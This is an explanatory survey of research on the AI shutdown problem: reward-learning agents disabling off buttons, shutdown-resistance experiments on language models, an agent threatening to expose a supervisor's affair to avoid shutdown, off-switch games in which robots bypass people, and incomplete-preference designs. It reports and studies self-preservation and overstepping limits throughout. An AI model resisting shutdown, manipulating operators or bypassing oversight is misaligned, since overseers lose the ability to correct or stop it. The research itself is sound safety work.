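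Suppose the direct route takes 12 steps. The agent scores 38 if it gets through and −100 if it doesn't, for an average of −31. If the detour over the button adds four steps, the agent scores 34 every time it takes it. The agent therefore earns more visible reward by disabling the switch. Leike and colleagues scored the agents on a separate performance measure, hidden from them, that is higher when they leave the button alone.

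Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network agents for a million steps each: the on-policy A2C and the off-policy Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning. They report that in the four environments where the hidden measure differs from the reward, including this one, both agents learned to collect the visible reward but scored poorly on the hidden measure. This is consistent with the proof for Q-learning, which applies when people override the agent's action. In this grid, the interruption is part of the environment, because an interrupted agent stays in place whatever action it chooses.

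In another of their environments, on-policy learning works better. An agent on its way to a gold coin can drink whisky for 5 extra points, but it then moves at random most of the time. Q-learning values the whisky as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. Sarsa, which is on-policy, learns that the agent rarely reaches the gold quickly after drinking, so it avoids the whisky.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes an agent that learned during training to leave its rewarding spot, disable a shutdown button and come back. The paper proposes switching the agent's inputs to a simulation when somebody presses the button. People can then move the real robot while the simulation shows the agent still on the rewarding spot, so it has nothing to learn from the interruption. This works only as long as the agent can't tell the simulation from the real world.

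### Shutdown tests on language models

A language model can foresee a shutdown because it can read about it beforehand. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested thirteen models in a study published in 2026. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it received a message that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. The experimenters counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and kept answering problems.

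Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had not been told to allow it. When the user told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the user added that it should shut down even if this interfered with its task, and in 2% when the user gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

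Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks unclear instructions explain most of this. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), the team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each set of instructions. The team used a stricter standard, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately requested the next problem and so let the shutdown happen.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied |
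|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Also allow a shutdown if one is announced | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| Same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

Under the last two sets of instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, with 500 runs each. All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the task. In its written reasoning, Gemini often treated the shutdown message as a possible part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind concludes that the test shows a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions and gives little evidence of a drive for self-preservation. In a one-week project run by BlueDot, a participant repeated the comparison on o4-mini with 100 runs per condition, and resistance fell from about 15% to zero with the clearer instructions.

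A reader of DeepMind's post replied that the original result still matters because the models had reasoned that staying on would help them finish the task, and the clearer instructions merely outweighed that reasoning. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful act that might help with a task. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that the goal of finishing an assigned task explains all the results, without assuming a more general tendency towards self-preservation. The two largely agree about what the models did but disagree about whether it is an early case of the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. It seems to be one, even if the models' only reason for staying on was to finish a particular task.

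Thorstad argues that the Palisade study gives little support to fears of catastrophe because it covers a single task in which no model could do serious harm, and most of the resistance under clear instructions came from Grok 4. He adds that DeepMind's instructions eliminated the problem. However, DeepMind didn't test Grok 4.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is a later study that covers newer models and more varied work. It uses recordings of AI agents doing programming and command-line tasks, and of developers working with coding assistants. The researchers cut each recording off partway through, inserted a shutdown request and recorded what a model did next. They tested seven models, each on 150 recordings with six kinds of request and ten cut-off points, for 63,000 tests in all. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from their authorised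 operator.

Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (a set of software bugs to fix), 3.6% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on the developer sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran the first two sets without the signature check. In another experiment, they hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. The correct response was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

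| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Much of what looks like resistance when there is no signature check may therefore be reasonable suspicion. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of unsigned requests, but it obeyed every signed request in this set and ignored all but one of the fakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all the unsigned requests but also stopped for most of the fakes.

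In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and been told it was genuine, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain all of them. Some models said they wanted to finish the task first. When Kimi K3 was warned that it had nearly used up its budget and ordered to stop, it took the warning as a reason to work faster. Many of these failures were mild, since Biyani and colleagues also counted a model that asked to postpone the shutdown or simply issued its next command.

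The low rates don't show that newer models have stopped behaving as models did in the Palisade study, because ShutdownMod only let models obey a request or not, whereas the Palisade study let them interfere with the shutdown itself. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would count as fully compliant. Thorstad describes an earlier experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) that made such manipulation possible. Claude 4, a model made by Anthropic, read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

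## Does uncertainty about its goal make an agent defer to people?

Utility indifference cancels an agent's motive to avoid shutdown, and safe interruptibility keeps the agent from learning one. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley instead tried to give the agent a reason to accept shutdown. Suppose a robot is trying to do what its owner wants but isn't sure what that is. If the owner reaches for the off switch, the robot has evidence that it is about to do something the owner wouldn't like.

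### A reward that only the person knows

The idea comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models a person and a robot as two players in a game. At each step both see the state s, both act, and both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each value that θ might have, and it learns more by watching what the person does.

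In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot adopts the reward function it infers, so one that watched its owner get coffee every morning might end up wanting coffee for itself. In the cooperative game, the robot's goal is always to maximise the person's reward, so it learns to make coffee for its owner. The ordinary method also assumes that people act as if the robot weren't there, whereas in the game a person can gain by teaching the robot.

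Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. A person makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly more. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. But the robot would then conclude that they much prefer staples and make 90 of them, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If the person makes one of each, their own items are worth only 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better overall by giving up 0.02 from their own work to show the robot their preferences more accurately.

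*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that a robot can also be limited in what it learns if it treats its owner as acting alone. Suppose the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee. Filling the kettle is the only good first step for tea, but for coffee the owner could equally well start by filling the kettle or grinding the beans. If the owner fills the kettle, the probability of tea rises to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two-thirds. Even if the robot assumes its owner is perfectly rational, this evidence can't raise the probability further, because an owner who wanted coffee might also have filled the kettle.

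Games in which each player has private information are usually very hard to solve. This one is easier because the person's only private information is θ, so the robot's best action depends only on the present state and its beliefs about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve it, which also works for people who aren't perfectly rational.

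### The off-switch game

Russell sums up the usual motive to avoid shutdown as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same four researchers examined this motive in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Their robot is considering an action that is worth x to a person. The person knows x, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

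- **Act** at once, bypassing the off switch. This is worth x.
- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Wait**, which means telling the person what it plans to do. The person can allow the action, for x, or switch the robot off, for 0.

A rational person allows the action when x is positive and presses the switch when x is negative. Waiting therefore brings whichever is larger, x or 0. Whatever x turns out to be, the larger of x and 0 is at least x and at least 0, and the same must be true of the averages:

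E[ max(x, 0) ] ≥ E[ x ] and E[ max(x, 0) ] ≥ 0.

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right sides are the values of acting and of switching off, so waiting is never worse than either. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks x could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −10. Acting now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If the robot waits, a rational person prevents the bad outcome, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot therefore leaves its switch alone, even though it is fairly confident that the action is good.

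This works only because the person's decision depends on x. If lightning had a 5% chance of switching the robot off while it waited, waiting would be worth 0.95 × 8 = 7.6, and the robot would do better to act. A robot that treats people as an ordinary part of the environment, like lightning, has the usual motive to disable its off switch.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. They allow a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

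0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 10 = 9 − 10e.

The value of deferring falls below 8, the value of acting at once, when the person's error rate, e, exceeds 10%, and the robot then stops deferring. If the robot were 99% confident that the action was good, it would stop deferring once the error rate exceeded 1%. In general, when the possible gain and loss are the same size and the robot thinks the action is probably good, it defers only if the person is less likely to make a mistake than the action is to be bad.

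A robot that is completely certain about x gains nothing by waiting for a person who never makes mistakes, and loses by waiting for one who sometimes does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to wait. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery shouldn't give the child an off switch.

They analyse one kind of human error in detail. The robot's belief about x is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the person makes more mistakes when less is at stake. The robot's incentive to wait, meaning the value of waiting minus the value of its next best option, is then

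Δ = σ² × E[ π′(x) ] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π(x) is the probability that the person allows an action worth x, and its slope π′(x) measures how strongly their decision responds to x. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows as the robot becomes less certain and the person becomes more discerning. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random.

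Designers could strengthen the robot's incentive to defer by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but the robot would then be less useful. In simulations, the robot was most valuable to its customers when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumptions about normal distributions and particular kinds of error. They treat a fallible person as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function, which lets them use ordinary game theory. For any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, they find that the robot's choice depends on just five numbers:

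- p, the probability that the action is good;
- g, its average value if it is good;
- b, its average value if it is bad, which is negative;
- r₊, the probability that the person decides correctly when the action is good; and
- r₋, the probability that they decide correctly when it is bad.

Acting is worth p × g + (1 − p) × b, and waiting is worth

p × r₊ × g + (1 − p) × (1 − r₋) × b.

The kind of mistake matters as well as its frequency. In the earlier example, a nervous supervisor who catches every bad action but also stops 12% of good ones makes waiting worth 0.9 × 0.88 × 10 = 7.92. This is less than 8, so the robot acts without waiting. A careless supervisor who never stops a good action but misses nine out of ten bad ones makes waiting worth 9 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, so the robot defers. The robot is also more willing to defer when the bad outcome is worse. If that outcome were worth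 −50, acting would be worth 4 and waiting 9 − 14e, so the robot would defer to anyone who made mistakes less than about 36% of the time.

### How obedient should a robot be?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that some disobedience is beneficial. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. In the paper's model, a person gives the robot an order at each step. The robot uses the orders to work out what the person wants, then decides whether to obey. The paper measures the robot's *autonomy advantage*, the extra reward it earns for the person compared with a robot that always obeys.

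If the robot's model of the person is correct, the best robot does at least as well as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the best robot also always obeys, which happens only if the person is perfectly rational. As the robot learns, it comes to follow orders only when they are the best ones available. People who give worse orders eventually gain more from this, but the gain takes longer to arrive because their orders are also worse evidence of what they want.

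The advantage can become a loss if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. For example, a delivery robot whose model includes speed and cost but not noise may treat an order to take a longer, quieter route at night as a mistake and ignore it. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than robots that always obeyed, so it is safer to include too many features than too few.

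Milli and colleagues also propose a test of the robot's model of human preferences. The robot obeys its first few orders (ten in their simulation) whatever they are, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action if each had been its first order. A robot that uses a common estimation method should nearly always follow a first order, unless no preferences in its model could make that order the best choice. Frequent disagreement therefore suggests that the model is missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err towards obedience.

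Ryan Carey is more worried about the mistakes such a test would miss. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, he describes a robot that can't tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one. When the person orders the better action, the robot records that its model predicted the order perfectly, so it passes the test and starts acting on its own. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

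Carey's main example is a single wrong sign in the robot's code. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a safe action is worth 1. In one robot out of ten, the programmers have typed a plus instead of the minus. When θ is 1, the faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 54, though its true value is −50. This happens 5% of the time and reduces the person's average payoff by 2.5. In the other cases they gain at most 2, so on average they would be better off without the robot.

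An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot thinks the action is better than shutting down whatever θ is. It values the action at 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1. The robot can learn a lot about θ when the person presses the switch, but nothing that would change its decision. The theorem that waiting is never worse doesn't apply, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person's reward are correct.

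A wrong prior (the robot's starting beliefs) has the same effect. If programmers assign zero probability to an action being harmful, no evidence can raise that probability, and the robot will treat any press of the switch as human error.

Carey then supposes the robot is hard-coded to shut down on command. The person can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the robot can reach its goal in a way that stops the switch from working, a faulty robot will do so and the losses return. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that can override everything else and is simple enough for programmers to verify. The robot would also need an incentive to keep the module, even when much of the rest of its code is wrong. He thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

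### Deference that runs out

Soares and colleagues had already raised a related objection in their 2015 paper on corrigibility. A robot that learns its goal needs a rule that specifies what the goal might be and what counts as evidence. The robot may be very unsure of its goal but have no doubt about the rule. Suppose its programmers have told it that laughter shows approval, but its owner laughs when nervous. The owner laughs when the robot drives fast, so the robot concludes that the owner loves speed. If the programmers try to correct the rule, the robot can foresee that the correction would make it slow down. Its current rule implies that slowing down would make the owner less happy, so it has a reason to resist. The robot accepts corrections to its goal, but it protects its rule for learning the goal just as an agent with a fixed goal protects that goal.

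The robot may also stop deferring even if the rule contains no mistake. It waits because the person might tell it something new, which becomes less likely as it learns. In the example with 10 and −10, waiting for a rational person is worth 1 more than acting when the chance of harm is 10%, but only 0.01 more when the chance is 0.1%. A tiny loss from waiting, or a very small chance of human error, then outweighs the benefit. Arbital calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

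Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If there were another, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. For example, suppose the person makes mistakes 5% of the time, so that waiting is worth 8.5. Suppose also that the robot could disable its switch and read the person's diary, that the diary would settle the question, and that the robot would lose a total of 0.2 in value by doing so. This would be worth 9 − 0.2 = 8.8, so the robot would read the diary rather than wait.

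Russell's side can reasonably reply that a robot with a correct model stops deferring only when it is more likely to be right than the person is, and at that point the person is better off if it acts. The robot also has a reason to defer even if it knows exactly what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the person may know some fact about the world that the robot doesn't. For example, a gardening robot might know exactly how much its owner values bonfires and hedgehogs, but not that a hedgehog is asleep in the woodpile it is about to light. It should stop if the owner runs out shouting.

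Designers can also have the robot consider a very wide range of goals, so that it rarely rules out the true one. A robot that sees its off switch as useful has a reason to keep it, unlike Carey's hard-coded robot, which only had a reason to bypass it.

This reply is convincing if the robot's model of people is roughly right, but it doesn't cover the case where the model is badly wrong, which is when people would most need the off switch. Carey adds that no computer could reason about every possible goal and world, so programmers will have to use approximations, any of which could leave out something that matters.

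### Robots that know more than people do

The owner can save the hedgehog only because they know something the robot doesn't, but a very capable robot may often know more than its owner. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the robot and the person each see only part of the situation. Both still want the same thing, and the person is perfectly rational.

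In one example, an assistant is about to run code that deletes some files. The person knows which version of the operating system they have but can't see the code. The assistant knows which version the code was written for but not which one the person has. All four combinations of the person's version and the code's version are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
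|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running unknown code averages −1 for them. A person with version 2.0 should agree, because it averages 2 for them. Always waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. The assistant does best if it runs the code for version 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has the code for version 2.0. The person still agrees only if they have version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore bypasses the person half the time, although it is uncertain and the person never makes a mistake.

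Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything the assistant knows, there is a best plan in which the assistant always defers, and that if the assistant knows everything the person knows, there is a best plan in which it never defers. A second example shows that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. The operating system now has three versions, and the six combinations are equally likely.

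| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, and the person should agree only if they have version 2.0. The average payoff is then (3 + 3) / 6 = 1. If the person can see the whole number, the assistant should run code A without asking and ask only when it has code B. The person then knows that a request means code B, so they agree unless they have version 1.0, and the average rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 6, or about 1.33. The assistant now asks only half the time because it uses requests to tell the person which code it has.

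Letting the assistant and the person communicate can have a similar effect. If the assistant can report everything it sees, it can safely leave every decision to the person. But if it can send only a few messages, allowing one more can change it from always waiting for the person's decision to hardly ever waiting.

In all these examples, the assistant bypasses the person because this gives the person a better result on average. Garber and colleagues caution that this may still be harmful, because a payoff function may not capture everything a person wants. They also don't know how often such cases come up in practice. Their game has a single round, and asking the person carries no penalty. They cite a 2022 analysis by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, which found that the main results of the original game also depend on asking carrying no penalty.

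*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Sven Neth, 2025) gives two more general reasons why an agent might not defer. One is that it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. The robot learns from the switch only what a person chose, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can infer what people want from their behaviour only if the observer already knows something about their biases.

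The agent also might not value learning at all. The proof that waiting is never worse closely follows a theorem in decision theory, which holds that free information can't lower the expected utility of an agent that will use it well. The theorem applies to agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximise expected utility. An agent that makes decisions in some other way may turn down free information, and it would then have no reason to wait for a person's answer.

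## Can shutdown be made safe with other kinds of preferences?

Most of the designs so far assume an agent that can rank any two outcomes. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems that suggest this assumption causes much of the trouble. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses its button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

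### When an agent will interfere with its button

In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is then 50%, 10% or 90%. If the agent prefers that the button stay unpressed, it will try to prevent a press. If it prefers a press, it will try to cause one. This holds for any agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
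- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't mind having tampered with the button, apart from the consequences.
- It doesn't care how probability is divided between outcomes that it finds equally good.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it prefers.

Designers could try to break the third condition by training the agent to dislike tampering with its button, but Thornley doubts that they could rely on this. Like the penalties that Soares and colleagues rejected, the dislike might not cover every way of tampering, such as building a decoy button. It might also be too weak to stop the agent when tampering offers an unusually large gain.

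The first theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about its button, but the second theorem shows that such agents are rare. The second theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are *complete*, which means that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. A small improvement to one prospect is enough to end exact indifference. For example, if you are indifferent between two mugs, you will prefer one of them once someone puts a dollar in it.

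Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It can have a short life or a long one, and discover zero to five facts in either. Among lives of the same length, it prefers those with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the theorem implies that the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other, which gives it a reason to interfere with its shutdown button.

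The third theorem concerns how much the agent will sacrifice to prevent shutdown. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and sees no value in an extra day on which it discovers nothing. It then prefers discovering nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today and being shut down, so it will give up today's 50 facts if it must to prevent the shutdown. A perfectly patient agent would give up as many as 100. Designers could make the agent less patient, but it would then be less useful because it wouldn't wait for larger gains.

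### Preferences only between lives of the same length

The second and third theorems both assume complete preferences, so Thornley proposes training an agent whose preferences are incomplete. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is the sequence of an agent's states and actions until shutdown.

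Suppose the fact-discovering agent could live two short lives, in which it discovers 3 or 5 facts, or two long ones, in which it discovers 4 or 40. A POST-agent prefers 5 facts to 3 in a short life and 40 to 4 in a long one, but it has no preference between either short life and either long one. No ordinary utility function can describe this agent, because the short life with 5 facts would need the same utility as both long lives, even though the agent prefers one long life to the other.

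Thornley uses "preference" only to describe behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it would always choose A over B, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. He points out that people lack preferences in this way too. You might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still do so when the mint has chocolate chips, even though you always choose mint with chips over plain mint. The POST-agent is more extreme, because no improvement to a long life, however large, makes it prefer that life to a short one.

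The argument that such an agent would allow shutdown also assumes that a competent agent with no preference between lives of different lengths won't give anything up to make one length more likely. Thornley calls this property *neutrality*. Similarly, if an ice cream shop chose your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you had no preference between any of the flavours on it, you wouldn't pay the owner a dollar to bias the wheel.

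In his example, an agent has learned the wrong goal and cares only about paperclips. It knows that people want to shut it down, and resisting takes resources that would have made one paperclip.

| | Paperclips if it lives one step | Paperclips if it lives two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

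An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of life. It allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip in a short life and one more in a long life. The two agents' goals are equally bad. Thornley offers POST as a defence for cases where designers have failed both to give an agent the right goal and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

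Neutrality alone doesn't make an agent useful, because it often doesn't determine which option the agent should choose. Suppose the agent works to increase its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 now and nothing later, or invest and earn nothing now and $3 later, with a 1% chance of shutdown in between. Earning now is better if the shutdown happens, and investing is better if it doesn't. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its utility for each length of time it might run and ignores how likely each length is. Earning now gives a total of 1 + 1 = 2 and investing gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

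Ignoring these probabilities can also lead to bad decisions. If the investment returned only $1.50, it would earn about $1.49 on average, compared with $1 for earning now. But the agent would score it 0 + 1.5 = 1.5, and so turn it down. Designers can reduce this problem by training the agent to give more weight to what happens in longer lives, but they have to choose the weights in advance.

### Training an agent to choose at random

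Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward function to produce this behaviour. The agent goes through the same small environment many times without remembering earlier runs. If it picks a coin of value c on run i, its reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number below 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen a life of this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a life of this length. The first factor shrinks each time the agent repeats a length. Dividing by m keeps longer lives from earning more reward just because they offer more coins.

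Suppose there are two possible lengths and two runs, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects the most it can. The reward for the first run is 1. The reward for the second is 0.9^0.5, or about 0.949, if the agent repeats its earlier length, and 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.054, if it changes. An agent that always chooses the same length earns about 1.949 in total. Alternating would earn more, but the agent can't do this because it doesn't remember its earlier choice. Its best option is to choose each length with equal probability in each run, which earns about 2.001 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward over more than one run chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible in each.

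The method was tested on simple agents in small grids. In the main grid, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Agents trained with an ordinary reward learned to press the button nearly every time. Agents trained with the new reward pressed it about half the time and took the best coin within reach either way. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

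Outside a grid, designers may not know m. In another test, Thornley and colleagues left out the division and made the reward for one length up to ten times the reward for the other. The agents still scored above 0.5 for neutrality, where 1 means choosing both lengths equally often and 0.5 means choosing the less common length about 11% of the time.

These agents used a table of actions and trained in one grid at a time. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 unseen ones. They used two common training methods, A2C and PPO. The A2C networks scored 0.75 for usefulness and 0.77 for neutrality, and the PPO networks scored 0.74 and 0.75. Their usefulness scores were 18% and 11% higher, respectively, than those of ordinary agents, perhaps because random choice kept them from fitting the training grids too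 closely.

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on written descriptions of similar grids, each offering five courses of action. They report the maximum score of 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality on new prompts. The models named in the online summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* are Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are small by current standards. Choosing between option (b) and option (c) at random is also very different from letting an operator end a task that the model is working on. These scores measure random choice between known lengths. The further claim that an agent trained this way won't give anything up to avoid a shutdown depends on Thornley's argument about competent agents.

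### Would a neutral agent ever resist?

An agent trained to choose at random between long and short lives might also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that it would do so only if it were certain how long it would live after each choice. A competent agent is never certain of this, because resistance might fail and the people who control the shutdown button might change their minds. Every length of life therefore remains possible whether or not the agent resists, and it does have preferences between gambles of that kind. It prefers the option that does better at each length, which is normally allowing shutdown.

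Another worry is that agents with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave them worse off, and that they might complete their preferences to protect themselves. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it lets past events affect present choices, but a designer only needs this behavior to be possible.

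The proof requires that the agent always give up something to resist shutdown. But a paperclip agent might build its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site, and so prevent shutdown without giving up anything. Thornley considers this problem manageable, because the agent isn't trying to avoid shutdown and people can install several buttons in different places.

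The agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown on its behalf. Thornley argues that the easiest way for it to get helpers is to copy itself, and the copies would be neutral too. To make a capable helper that isn't neutral, it would probably have to train one, which people could watch for. Soares and colleagues wanted a stronger assurance than this, that the agent would have a positive reason to build obedient successors.

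The most difficult case is when survival itself is evidence. Suppose the paperclip agent thinks that surviving after resisting would show it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips in the second step. It then expects resisting to give it 0 paperclips instead of 1 in a short life, but 10 instead of 3 in a long one, so neutrality no longer requires it to allow shutdown.

Thornley replies that if the agent allowed shutdown and survived, that would be good news too, because it would suggest that people were willing to let it work. Surviving after resisting only slightly would also be better evidence of power than surviving after resisting hard, so an agent that resisted would do so very little. In his example, the minimal effort raises the chance of a long life from 10% to 10.01%. He adds that people could give agents more to lose by resisting, for instance by refusing to trade with those that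 try it.

However, he chose the 10.01% figure for the example. A very capable agent might find a way to resist that is effective and uses few resources, such as one persuasive email. Neutrality+ doesn't help here either. If the agent expects 11 paperclips from resisting this way and surviving, then with both lengths weighted equally, resisting scores 0 + 11 = 11 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent would resist.

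### Putting obedience first

Designers could instead keep complete preferences but rank obedience above everything else. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi (2025) objects to training methods that merge all of an agent's norms into a single learned reward. Under such a reward, a bonus for obeying shutdown commands would fail as a fixed payoff does, because the agent would disobey as soon as staying on was worth more than the bonus.

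Nayebi separates the reward into five objectives, in strict order of priority:

1. deferring to people;
2. preserving their access to the off switch;
3. telling the truth;
4. having little impact on the world beyond the task; and
5. doing the task, for a bounded reward.

The agent pursues each objective only as far as higher-ranked objectives allow. In practice, each objective has a weight large enough to outweigh everything below it, which is possible because the task reward has a limit. For example, the assistant in Garber and colleagues' game that ran file-deleting code without asking would always ask under Nayebi's order, because the task reward ranks last.

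Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of that game. For longer tasks, including ones in which the agent creates other agents, he proves only that the probability of violating a safety condition stays below a bound if the agent has learned each objective with only a small error and plans nearly optimally. No such guarantee covers an agent that an attacker has altered. He proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever violate the conditions, although people can check this over a limited period.

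These results assume accurate measures of deference and honesty. Thornley's objection to training an aversion to button tampering also applies here, because no simple formula defines manipulation. If the measure of deference misses some kinds of manipulation, ranking it first doesn't prevent them. Strict priority can also lead to the endless checking that Soares and colleagues warned about.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas. "Non-Archimedean" here means that no amount of one good can make up for a loss of another, as with strict priorities. The paper treats each of the agent's options as an instruction to shut down or not, paired with an ordinary action. One of its conditions is that preferences about the instruction and preferences about the action don't depend on each other.

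### Agents that want to be shut down

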